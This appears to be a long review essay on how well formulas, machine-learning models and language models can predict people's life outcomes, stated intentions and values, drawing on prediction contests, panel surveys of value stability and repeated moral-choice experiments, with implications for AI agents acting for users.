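It is easier for a formula to outperform an assessor who meets a candidate for a day than someone who has known her for years. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A linear formula predicted their scores from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Its predictions correlated with the volunteers' scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgments.

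The test favoured the computer because it used volunteers' descriptions of themselves as the correct answers. The formula had learned from other volunteers how people describe themselves, while a friend may have noticed things that a volunteer wouldn't admit on a questionnaire. The study is now mostly of historical interest, but it showed that being close to a person doesn't guarantee an advantage in judging them. In hospitals, assuming that a patient wants what most patients want has been as accurate as relatives' guesses.

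Simple methods have also done well against language models. An actuarial rule beat GPT-4o in Jiang and colleagues' World Values Survey test, and decision trees, which sort people with a series of simple questions, have matched a frontier language model. Such methods have an advantage when many other people have already answered the question, because they can learn from those answers. When nobody has answered it, these methods have no data to fit, and a language model is in much the same position as Goldberg's psychologists.

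Replacing a language model with a formula that imitates it, as Goldberg did with human experts, might improve predictions only slightly. Goldberg's formulas beat the experts they imitated because they were more consistent, and the simulations that Park and colleagues tested already gave mostly the same answers from run to run. A consistent model can still weigh facts badly, but a formula that imitates it would copy much of that error.

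### The broken leg

The main objection to formulas is that an expert may know a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In the standard example, which comes from Meehl himself, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher then learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone sensible would discard the prediction. Each such fact may be rare, but there are many of them, so together they could affect a lot of people. A shopping agent's formula might predict from years of purchases that a user will want wine, even though the user stopped drinking last week.

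Grove and Meehl argue that experts' departures from a formula can't be doing much good on balance. On a yes-or-no question, an expert and a formula are equally accurate when they agree. An expert who was right in most of the cases where they disagree would therefore be more accurate overall, but the comparative studies show that experts usually don't outperform formulas.

But this argument covers all disagreements, and many of them don't involve special facts. Suppose an expert and a formula each judge 100 cases.

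| Type of case | Number | Formula right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 70 | 54 | 54 |
| Expert weighs the same facts differently | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Expert knows a special fact | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 68 |

The expert does worse than the formula overall, although he is right in four of the five cases where he knows something special. Someone who followed the formula except in those five cases would get 73 right. Grove and Meehl accept that this could happen, but they recommend overriding a formula only on very clear grounds. They point out that the broken leg is unusual because nobody doubts that the cast is there or what it prevents. A parole board that sees remorse in a prisoner can be wrong about the remorse and about whether remorse matters.

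The evidence on how often special knowledge helps is mostly indirect. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separately scored the cases where experts deliberately overrode a formula. Goldberg's psychologists gained about 0.05 in correlation from patterns outside the linear formula, but those patterns lay in the same 11 scores, so the figure doesn't measure the value of facts outside those scores. Yu and Kuncel cite research on human judgment in which knowledge missing from the formula added very little. Their own assessors did worse than a formula with equal weights, even though they may also have seen résumés and met the candidates. These findings suggest that special knowledge seldom raises an expert's overall accuracy to that of a formula. They don't show how well an expert would do by overriding the formula only in genuine broken-leg cases.

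That question matters more for language models than it did for Meehl's clinicians. A regression can use the news that someone has stopped drinking only if a researcher has already created a variable for it, whereas a language model can read it in a message. This could make the model more accurate if it relies on such details only when they are relevant. Yu and Kuncel warn that people apply red flags where they don't belong because the stories behind them are compelling, and a language model could make the same mistake.

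### Better than an expert, but still inaccurate

When Dawes argued for using a formula in graduate admissions, a dean objected that the formula's correlation with later faculty ratings was only 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the committee's judgments. "Twice nothing is nothing," the dean wrote. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable.

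Both had a point. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.4 means that the formula puts two randomly chosen students in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 56% for the committee and 50% for chance. That gain is useful to a university that ranks hundreds of applicants, but when the formula compares one applicant with another, it is still wrong more than a third of the time. The best formula for the psychiatric patients explained only 21% of the variance in diagnoses, and the best weights for the job candidates explained between 6% and 16% of the variance in performance.

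Noise in the outcomes explains only part of this. Dawes put the reliability of the faculty ratings at 0.67, which would allow a correlation of up to about 0.82, and his best simple formula reached 0.48. Most of the gap must come from information missing from the three facts about each applicant, or from patterns that a weighted sum couldn't express. Researchers later tried to predict the course of people's lives using far more facts and algorithms better at finding patterns, but they struggled to beat a formula with four variables.

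## Contests to predict life outcomes from rich data

When one research team predicts people's lives badly, it may have chosen a poor method. A contest makes that explanation less likely because many teams predict the same outcome from the same data, using any method they like. The organizers withhold the answers for some of the people and score every team on those people, so no team can fit its model to the answers used for scoring.

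### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known contest of this kind used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They had also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. This produced 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

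*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports how 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two were the child's school grades and grit, or persistence. The other four were whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Each team received the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

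The best R-squared was about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R-squared of 0.2 means the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone, while an R-squared of 0.05 means it is only 2.5% smaller. These scores are slightly inflated because the organizers used the same families to pick the best of 160 entries and to report its score.

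The organizers' baseline was a regression with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was nine. This regression was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

The teams made similar predictions despite using very different methods. For every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining entries improved accuracy very little. Weak predictions tend to agree, so this similarity doesn't show that the teams had found every useful pattern in the data. When a model can predict little of the variation between families, its best guesses are near the average. At an R-squared of 0.05, well-calibrated predictions have a standard deviation only about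 22% as large as that of the outcomes (√0.05), so they will be close together even if every team has missed the same pattern.

The teams also predicted poorly for the same families. The size of the error depended far more on the family than on the technique a team used. Grades were hardest to predict for children whose grades were unusually high or low, and the errors for eviction were largest for families who had been evicted.

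### From six outcomes to 484

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes recorded at age 15, from how often the teenager ate breakfast to the household's income. They spent hundreds of hours cleaning the earlier data, which gave them more than 15,000 variables, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on some families and scored it on others, so that a model that did well by chance wouldn't inflate the results.

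The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, defined as the gain in R-squared over a single-variable regression, and found a median of 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R-squared was 0.35, the median skill was 0.06.

| Outcome at age 15 | R-squared, chosen model | R-squared, one variable |
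|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Teenager's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Teenager's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 | – |

Most of the outcomes near the top of the list change slowly, so an earlier measurement predicts them well. Height was a rare case where complex models did much better than the simple regression, with a gain of 0.29, because the regression's only variable was the teenager's sex. When the researchers added the child's height relative to others at age nine, the simple regression also reached 0.62. The predictions of the thousands of models therefore rested mostly on tall children becoming tall teenagers and boys ending up taller than girls.

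On the five outcomes that appeared in both studies, the automated procedure scored close to the contest's winners, though a team that spends months on one outcome might do better. A more serious limitation is that Cantrell and colleagues used standard software and did not try newer models such as TabPFN, which learns from many other tables of data before it sees the one in question. They consider it an open question how much newer methods would improve their results. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) took an approach related to TabPFN's. They wrote out life events from a long-running survey as text and used them to tune a language model with 24 billion parameters, so that its general knowledge could make up for the small number of people in such surveys.

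### What the models missed in 40 families

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They chose many families in which a teenager's grades were much better or worse than the contest's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know how the teenager's grades compared with the prediction.

Bella (all the names are pseudonyms) had a settled early childhood. Her parents married soon after her birth and both had steady jobs. Then her father died. By 15 she was fighting at school and struggling in class, and she later dropped out.

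Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the one term whose grades the survey recorded, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. When his mother realized this was happening, she stopped letting him work in the basement, and he got As in later years.

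Both events happened after the researchers had collected the data for the predictions, so no algorithm could have used them. Bella's loss changed the course of her education, while Charles had one bad spell. If the outcome had been his average over all his years in high school, the model's prediction might have been roughly right.

In other cases the important fact already existed, but the data did not contain it. While Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, an elderly neighbour looked after Lola before school, and her grandparents' address got her into a better school. Her grades averaged 3.75, while the model had predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That option covered both mild distance and relationships like hers, in which she and her mother fought physically and her mother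 sometimes called the police. Her grades averaged 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

These stories are persuasive, perhaps more than they should be. People who look back on a bad year can usually find a cause, and some children who lose a father keep up their grades. A model that included every death would still have to predict which children would struggle afterwards. From the interviews, we can learn what kinds of facts were missing, but not how much they would have improved accuracy.

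Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the missing facts were too varied. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness, and a wealthy family from another state had mentored another child for years. A survey could ask about landlords and mentors, but most such questions would matter to very few families.

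### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest with much better conditions. Using information up to the end of 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023.

In one part of the contest, teams used a survey with more than 30,000 variables on subjects such as health, personality, religion, values and plans for children. They knew the outcome for 987 people and had to predict it for another 395. In the other part, a smaller group of teams used government registers to train models on the income, jobs, education, homes and family ties of about 4 million people.

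Most people don't have a child in any given three years, so a model that always predicts "no child" is right 85% of the time in the register data. The organizers therefore scored entries by F1, which ignores correct predictions of "no child". It combines precision, the share of predicted parents who did have a child, with recall, the share of actual new parents whom the model identified:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

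A perfect model scores 1. Converted to 1,000 people, the results of the best models look roughly like this:

| Per 1,000 people | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had a child | 150 | 220 |
| Model predicted a child | 175 | 160 |
| Model predicted a child and was right | 96 | 145 |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| All predictions correct | 87% | 91% |
| Correct if always predicting "no child" | 85% | 78% |

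The survey model made few false alarms but missed a third of the new parents. Its lead over the register model is smaller than it looks, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, which lowered the survey model's score to 0.68 and 0.63. But the survey model also had the smaller squared error when they tested both models on the same people. Survey answers from about 1,000 people were therefore at least as useful for this prediction as official records on 4 million.

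The winners in both parts used gradient-boosted decision trees, a well-established method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Two teams tried newer methods on the registers. One trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on sequences of life events. The other fine-tuned a language model on life histories written as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the trees. The language model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small even by the standards of 2024, and the secure computing facility limited how long the team could run it. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how a frontier model from 2026 would do with the same records.

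### What people said they intended

A regression that used only one survey question, about whether and when people intended to have a child, scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models beat it. When the researchers removed this information from two strong models and retrained them, performance dropped substantially, so the thousands of remaining variables could not replace it.

Sivak and colleagues also compared the winners with a regression on basic facts such as age, education, partner and existing children. It scored 0.19 on the registers and 0.25 on the survey, about a third of the winning scores. This comparison exaggerates the winners' skill. The regression predicted a child only when the estimated chance was above 50%, a high threshold for an uncommon event, while several teams tuned their thresholds to raise F1. Predicting a child for everybody would have scored 0.26 on the registers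 and 0.36 on the survey, higher than the regression. The intentions question is a much better baseline, and the best model improved on it by 0.12.

### A simulated ceiling for births

Even a couple who both want a child may, by chance, not have one within three years. To estimate how much this randomness limits prediction, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population whose ages, partners and intentions came from real survey respondents. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child kept trying to conceive. The simulation used rates from research on human reproduction to randomly determine whether and in which month they conceived, and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. A few people who didn't want a child had one because contraception failed.

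The researchers then trained a model on the simulated people. They gave it each person's age, partnership status and intentions, so only luck could cause errors. Its performance depended on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

| Share of births due to failed contraception | Ceiling on F1, registers | Ceiling on F1, survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 17% (all unplanned births in the Netherlands) | 0.88 | 0.86 |

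The true ceiling could be higher, because the simulation treats much of the difference in how easily people conceive as luck, although medical or genetic data might predict it. But it could also be lower, because the simulated people never change their minds, separate, or disagree with their partner about having children. Real intentions are less firm. Of 337 women in the survey who had a partner and expected no more children, 12 had a child within three years. Sivak and colleagues think the simulation probably leaves out more chance than it wrongly includes, which would make the true ceiling lower than their estimate.

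Luck in conception and pregnancy can't account for all the errors. To reach the simulated ceiling, the best survey model's recall would have to rise from 66% to at least 83% with no loss of precision. Over the whole contest, recall among the high-precision entries rose by only eight points. The remaining errors come from an unknown mix of missing information, weaknesses in the models and kinds of luck that the simulation leaves out, such as losing a job or meeting someone new.

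### Were the samples too small?

The Fragile Families teams had 12,942 variables but outcomes for only 2,121 families to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert narrowed the list to 1,000 variables, a model that considered only single variables and pairs would have 500,500 effects to estimate. In a sign of this difficulty, the model Cantrell and colleagues selected did worse than the one-variable regression for 31% of their outcomes, even though that regression was among the candidates. They would have made this mistake less often with more families. Some of the error in both studies was therefore learning error.

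The best model trained on the Dutch registers scored 0.50 when the researchers used about as many people as the survey had, and 0.59 when they used all 4 million. Nearly all of this gain came from the first 100,000 people. With all 4 million, the model still scored far below even the lower ceiling of 0.88.

The American sample was about a fiftieth of the size at which the Dutch curve levels off, so more families would probably have helped. An R-squared of 0.05 or 0.2 therefore shouldn't be taken as the limit of what those variables can predict. But the gains might have been modest, since a sample thousands of times larger raised F1 by only 0.09 in the Dutch data.

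The curve also describes only one model and one outcome. A model can stop improving because it is too simple to use more data, so a more flexible one might have kept learning. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that very different methods reached similar scores and that combining them didn't help. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents. We would expect such shared failures if the registers lacked the relevant facts, although the models could also have shared a weakness.

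Adding a different source of information helped more. Giving the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. Both scores are for a version trained only on people with register predictions. Part of the gain came from the register model's additional variables and part from its much larger sample.

### From life outcomes to values

Predicting a life outcome requires predicting future events. Charles's grades depended on where he sat during one term, years after the last interview the model could use. What a person values today can't depend on what will happen to her next year, and someone who wants to know can ask her today. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be more predictable when an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts it well, or when very little time, such as a day, separates the data from the outcome. An AI agent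 that has its user's recent opinions and has to act this afternoon often has both advantages, so poor predictions of teenagers' grades are weak evidence that it would fail to predict its user's values.

In another respect, values are harder to predict. Official records of births are very accurate, but answers about values are noisier and can differ from one survey to the next even when nothing important has happened in between.

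The 484 outcomes in Cantrell and colleagues' study include some statements about values and a few related attitudes and habits. All of them were predicted across a six-year gap, so they can't show how well a model could predict someone's current values. But they can still be used to compare values with other outcomes for the same families, using the same methods.

| Question at age 15 | Who answered | R-squared, chosen model | R-squared, one variable |
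|---|---|---|---|
| My religious faith is an important guide for my daily life | Caregiver | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| How often do you attend religious services? | Caregiver | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| The police create more problems than they solve | Teenager | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| I have a great deal of respect for the police | Teenager | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Laws are made to be broken | Teenager | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| It's okay to do anything you want | Teenager | 0.00 | −0.01 |
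| How important is it to you to graduate from college? | Teenager | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The caregivers' answers about religion were in the most predictable tenth of all 484 outcomes, so at least one value is easier to predict than most facts about a family's life. The teenagers' values were almost impossible to predict from their childhoods. Outcomes about parents were generally easier to predict than outcomes about teenagers, with a median R-squared of 0.11 versus 0.02. One possible reason is that interviewers had already asked the parents many of the same questions in earlier years, while some questions for teenagers would have made no sense to a nine-year-old. But parents were also more predictable on questions first asked when the children were 15. Adults may be more settled, although the study can't rule out other explanations. The scores also don't measure how many of the teenagers would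 have answered differently a week later.

Researchers usually measure values by averaging the answers to several questions, which cancels out some of the noise and should make values easier to predict than many of the outcomes in these contests. In Cantrell and colleagues' study, scales that combine several items had a median R-squared of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes. A randomly chosen scale was more predictable than a randomly chosen other outcome 66% of the time. But 0.06 is still very low, and averaging can't add information about a person that is missing from the data. A broad scale of teenagers' engagement, perseverance, optimism, connectedness and happiness had an R-squared of 0.00.

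The Dutch result on intentions is more encouraging, because a stated intention has much in common with a stated value. An intention sums up hopes, worries and circumstances that no official record contains. It may also be a better measure of what people want than its score of 0.64 suggests. If a woman said she wanted a child and then didn't conceive, the contest counted her answer as an error, even though it may have accurately described her wishes.

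The question about intentions also asked specifically about the event that the teams had to predict, including its timing. The same survey covered values, religion, politics and personality, but those answers did not make up for the loss of the intentions question, at least with a sample of about 1,000 people. This makes sense because someone can care about family more than anything else and still not want another child. A detailed profile of a person's general values may likewise be a poor substitute for asking about the decision at hand. For an agent booking a summer trip, knowing whether its user is willing to fly this year is probably more useful than knowing how highly she ranks the environment.

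## Panel surveys of how stable values are

In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions again after months or years to see whether they have changed their minds. An ordinary opinion poll can't show this. If 60% of a country supports a policy in two successive years, the supporters may be the same people both times, or millions may have switched in each direction.

With three or more interviews, researchers can also study what happens after an answer changes. Someone who has changed her mind should keep giving the new answer, while someone who gave a careless answer should return to her usual one. An AI agent that learns from its user's past answers should rely on the latest answer in the first case and average all the answers in the second.

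### Converse's coin flippers

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a panel of American voters interviewed several times between 1956 and 1960. He reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that only about 65% of people took the same side of a typical policy question in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. He estimated from congressional voting records that 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

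People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as those in the second did. If opinions had been changing gradually, the second interview's answers should have predicted better. Converse concluded that, on each question, some people had a fixed opinion and nearly everyone else answered at random. This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity, a question on which fewer than 20% of voters seemed to have a real opinion. It fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

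If the model is right, 13 matching answers in 20 mean that 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% are flipping coins (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65). The best possible predictor would then be right 65% of the time. But if each person leans towards one side or the other and all are equally noisy, the same agreement means the best predictor would be right 77% of the time. When the public is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, data from three interviews fit both accounts equally well, so a near-perfect fit is weaker evidence for coin flipping than it looks.

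### Noisy questions or noisy people

In 1975 another political scientist, Christopher Achen, replied that most people do have stable positions, and that survey questions measure them badly. The sociologist David Heise had already published a way to separate noise from change using three interviews. Suppose each answer is a person's underlying position plus independent noise, the reliability ρ is the same each time, and positions change step by step. The correlations between the interviews then give the reliability:

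ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ ÷ r₁₃

If all three correlations between interviews are 0.4, reliability is 0.4, and the underlying positions correlate at 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. On this reading, the underlying positions were perfectly stable, and measurement error produced the pattern that Converse took for randomness. If the correlation between the first and third interviews were 0.2 and the other two stayed at 0.4, reliability would be 0.8, and the underlying positions would correlate at 0.25 over the whole period.

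Converse had anticipated the objection. He found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on that issue, almost as stable as party loyalty. He argued that the same wording could work well for these people and badly for everyone else only if the people themselves differed. But *Static stability and evolving constraint*, which analyses panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, finds stable preferences at all levels of political sophistication after allowing for measurement error. Both findings can be true, because someone who knows little about politics in general may still care a lot about one issue.

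### What averaging reveals

If people's answers are unstable because of noise, averaging several questions on the same subject should make them more stable. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this in *The Strength of Issues* and found that people's positions on broad policy areas were much more stable than their answers to single questions.

The Spearman–Brown formula applies to different questions on one subject as well as to repeated measurements. If k questions each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at r, their sum has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, of which k²r comes from what the questions share. The scale's reliability is the shared part divided by the total, which simplifies to kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). For ten questions that correlate at 0.4, this is 4 ÷ 4.6, or 0.87.

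| Questions averaged | Reliability if they correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

If everyone answered at random, the questions wouldn't correlate and averaging wouldn't help, so the result refutes the most extreme reading of Converse. But it doesn't show that everyone has an opinion. Suppose 40% of people, split evenly between two sides, take their side's position on all ten questions, and the other 60% flip a coin each time. The questions still correlate at 0.4 and the scale still has a reliability of 0.87, because the coin flippers' averages bunch in the middle and the others' are at the two ends. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) object to the measurement-error view on similar grounds, because noise in the questions and noise in people's opinions can look alike in the data.

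Averaging also hides stable exceptions. Lauderdale and colleagues divide the variation in people's answers into a part their other opinions predict, a stable part peculiar to the person, and an unstable part. A man who supports nearly every environmental policy but has always opposed wind farms near his village gets a high score on an environmental scale, which hides an objection that an agent acting for him would need to know about.

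### The same question twice in one sitting

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) argue that neither bad questions nor a lack of opinions explains most of the instability in people's survey answers. In most of their experiments, people chose between two invented candidates, made a few similar choices, and then saw the first pair again. Nothing relevant could have changed in so short a time, and they found no sign that people remembered the earlier question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people switched candidates.

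Rewriting four questions from a national election survey to fix known faults made no clear difference to how often people switched answers. Zaller and Feldman (1992) theorized that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind. Jenke and King tested this by putting the same priming question before both choices, which should have brought the same considerations to mind, but people switched about as often as before.

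Answers were more consistent when people put in more effort. Those who spent about two seconds on a question switched answers as often as if they had flipped a coin. The rate of switching fell with more time, but levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining switching to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in how people decide even when they know what they want.

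Their most direct evidence for this is less convincing. They told people that one candidate had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. The rational choice is to pick that candidate every time, but 45% didn't, and the average over eight such experiments was about 50%. But people who split their votes may be hedging on purpose rather than choosing at random.

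Whatever the cause, a switching rate of 23% means even the best possible predictor of these choices would be right between 77% and 87% of the time. These figures shouldn't be applied to values, because people may waver more easily between two invented candidates than over something they have cared about for years.

### How stable Schwartz's values are

Researchers who study values over time mostly report rank-order stability, the correlation between people's scores on a value in two surveys. It is high if the people who cared most about security in the first survey still care most about it in the second. The correlation can stay high even if the whole group comes to care more about security.

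The table compares four panels. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers teenagers, and *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) covers people in their twenties. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers a panel representing the Dutch population, and *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) covers Germans who were 21 on average in 1990.

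| Panel | People | Time between surveys | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 465 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Twenties | 270 | 4 years | 0.69 on average, then 0.77 over the next 4 years |
| Dutch population | 1,599 | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average |
| Dutch population | 1,599 | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Germans, three of Schwartz's four wider groups | About 900 to 3,300 | Successive surveys, 1990 to 2016 | 0.43 to 0.55 at first, 0.64 to 0.72 at the end |

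Differences between the panels may partly reflect their questionnaires, some of which are noisier than others. Within the German panel, stability generally rose as people approached their late forties, although the number of people in each comparison also changed. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their values highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values declined after age 50. The COVID-19 pandemic seems to have had little effect on people's values. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for the four wider groups of values.

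Much of the apparent change in the Dutch figures appears to be noise. The average correlation fell to 0.53 after one to three years, but was still 0.44 after 12. If the early drop were all noise, people's underlying values would correlate at 0.83 over 12 years (0.44 ÷ 0.53). That is an upper limit, because some people must really have changed between neighbouring surveys.

How one person ranks her own values may matter more for a personal agent. Leijen and colleagues correlated each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with the same person's ranking in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of people were below 0.47. Among the youngest generation, aged 16 and over at the start, the median was 0.51.

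Most people rank benevolence high and power low, so even two strangers' rankings tend to agree. These shared priorities also raise the correlation between one person's earlier and later profiles. In the study of teenagers, that correlation averaged 0.66, but only 0.45 for the part of the profile that distinguished the person from the average teenager.

In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) found that scores on a value were more stable among people who considered it important. The stability of personality traits didn't depend on their strength in this way. The researchers asked 2,875 Australians to pick the most and least important values from short lists, and repeated the survey two years later. Only 39% of those who took the first survey also took the last, and they were older than those who dropped out, which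 may have made values look more stable overall.

### Settled positions or lasting change

To find out whether changed answers last, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two accounts. In the first, people keep updating, so each new answer starts from the previous one. In the second, they have a settled position, and events or moods move their answers away from it only temporarily. The researchers combined the two in one equation, where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's answers in three successive interviews:

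Predicted y₃ = α + β × [φ × y₂ + (1 − φ) × y₁]

The weight φ measures how much more the second answer matters than the first. If people have settled positions, both answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update and answer without noise, the first answer adds nothing once the second is known, and φ is 1. β measures how well the two answers together predict the third.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this to 183 questions and scales from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They used three panels from between 2006 and 2014, each interviewed three times over four years. They found no evidence of updating for about 40% of the items, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

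One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If nobody had really changed their mind, about half of the 257 would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did, about 18 more than half. Kiley and Vaisey take this excess as the evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably about twice that, because 37 people who had changed for good, plus half of the other 220, would also add up to 147. That is still less than 2% of the sample.

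Updating was more common where the world had changed or something outside the person helped the change last. All six questions about gay rights showed updating, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Party switching and starting to attend church showed it too. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but that value came mainly from the panel in which the president changed between the first two interviews, so people were judging a different administration. Age made a consistent difference for only 22 items, and younger people updated more on 14 of them.

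The method tends to understate lasting change. Noisy answers pull φ towards 0.5, because the first answer still helps to predict the third even if people have updated. If everyone's opinion shifts by the same amount, α absorbs the shift. Four years is also a short time in which to marry, have a child or lose a parent. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes and values change after major transitions.

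Some of this change is predictable. Over the 12 years of the Dutch study, the youngest generation came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. A model given a user's age can allow for such a trend, but not for how that user departs from it.

### What twin studies measure

Researchers use twin studies to learn where lasting differences between people come from. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their values than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes, assuming that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions. Lake and colleagues cite research estimating that values are about as heritable as personality traits.

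Suppose a value score correlates at 0.40 between identical twins and 0.25 between fraternal twins. In the simplest model, genes account for 30% of the variation, which is twice the difference between the two correlations. The family environment that twins share accounts for another 10%. The remaining 60%, which researchers call the "non-shared environment", includes everything that makes identical twins from the same home differ, such as their friends, jobs, marriages and illnesses, as well as noise in the questionnaire.

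If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.70, noise makes up 30 of those 60 percentage points. The other 30 are lasting differences, which a model could learn from a person's own history or earlier answers. A person's earlier score would then correlate with their next one at 0.70, while their identical twin's score would correlate with it at only 0.40. A large non-shared environment therefore limits prediction from genes and upbringing, but not from what the person has said and done since.

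### A stable value and an unstable answer

Suppose a model had an exact measure of how much each person cares about the environment, and used it to predict answers to the ten questions that correlate with each other at 0.4. It could explain 87% of the variation in people's average scores but only 40% of the variation in their answers to any one question. If answers to that question correlate at 0.6 when researchers ask it again, stable exceptions like the wind farms account for another 20%, which the model could predict if it also had data on people's views of that subject. The remaining 40% is noise or temporary change.

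A user can therefore put nature near the top of her values for 12 years and still give different answers in March and June about paying more to take a train. Similarly, people in experiments sometimes reverse a moral choice within days. Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest that the agent should usually weigh the user's two answers about equally, unless something in her life or the choice has changed.

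## Experiments in which people change their moral choices

Unlike panel surveys, some experiments repeat the same moral questions within days, when there is little reason for anyone's values to have moved.

### Who should get the kidney?

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers which of two invented patients should receive the only kidney available. In the larger of their two studies, each description gave five facts, including how many years of life the patient would gain and how long they had been waiting. Volunteers judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the layout each time to make the repeated pairs harder to recognize.

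One study recruited 30 people and the other 82, but the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. The studies measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched that person's more frequent choice. In the larger study, stability averaged 99% on three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% on three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

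These figures compare each answer with the person's usual one, so they are higher than retest agreement would be. Given how much people varied, 86% stability corresponds to about 80% retest agreement. People therefore switched on contested kidney choices almost as often as Jenke and King's participants switched between invented candidates.

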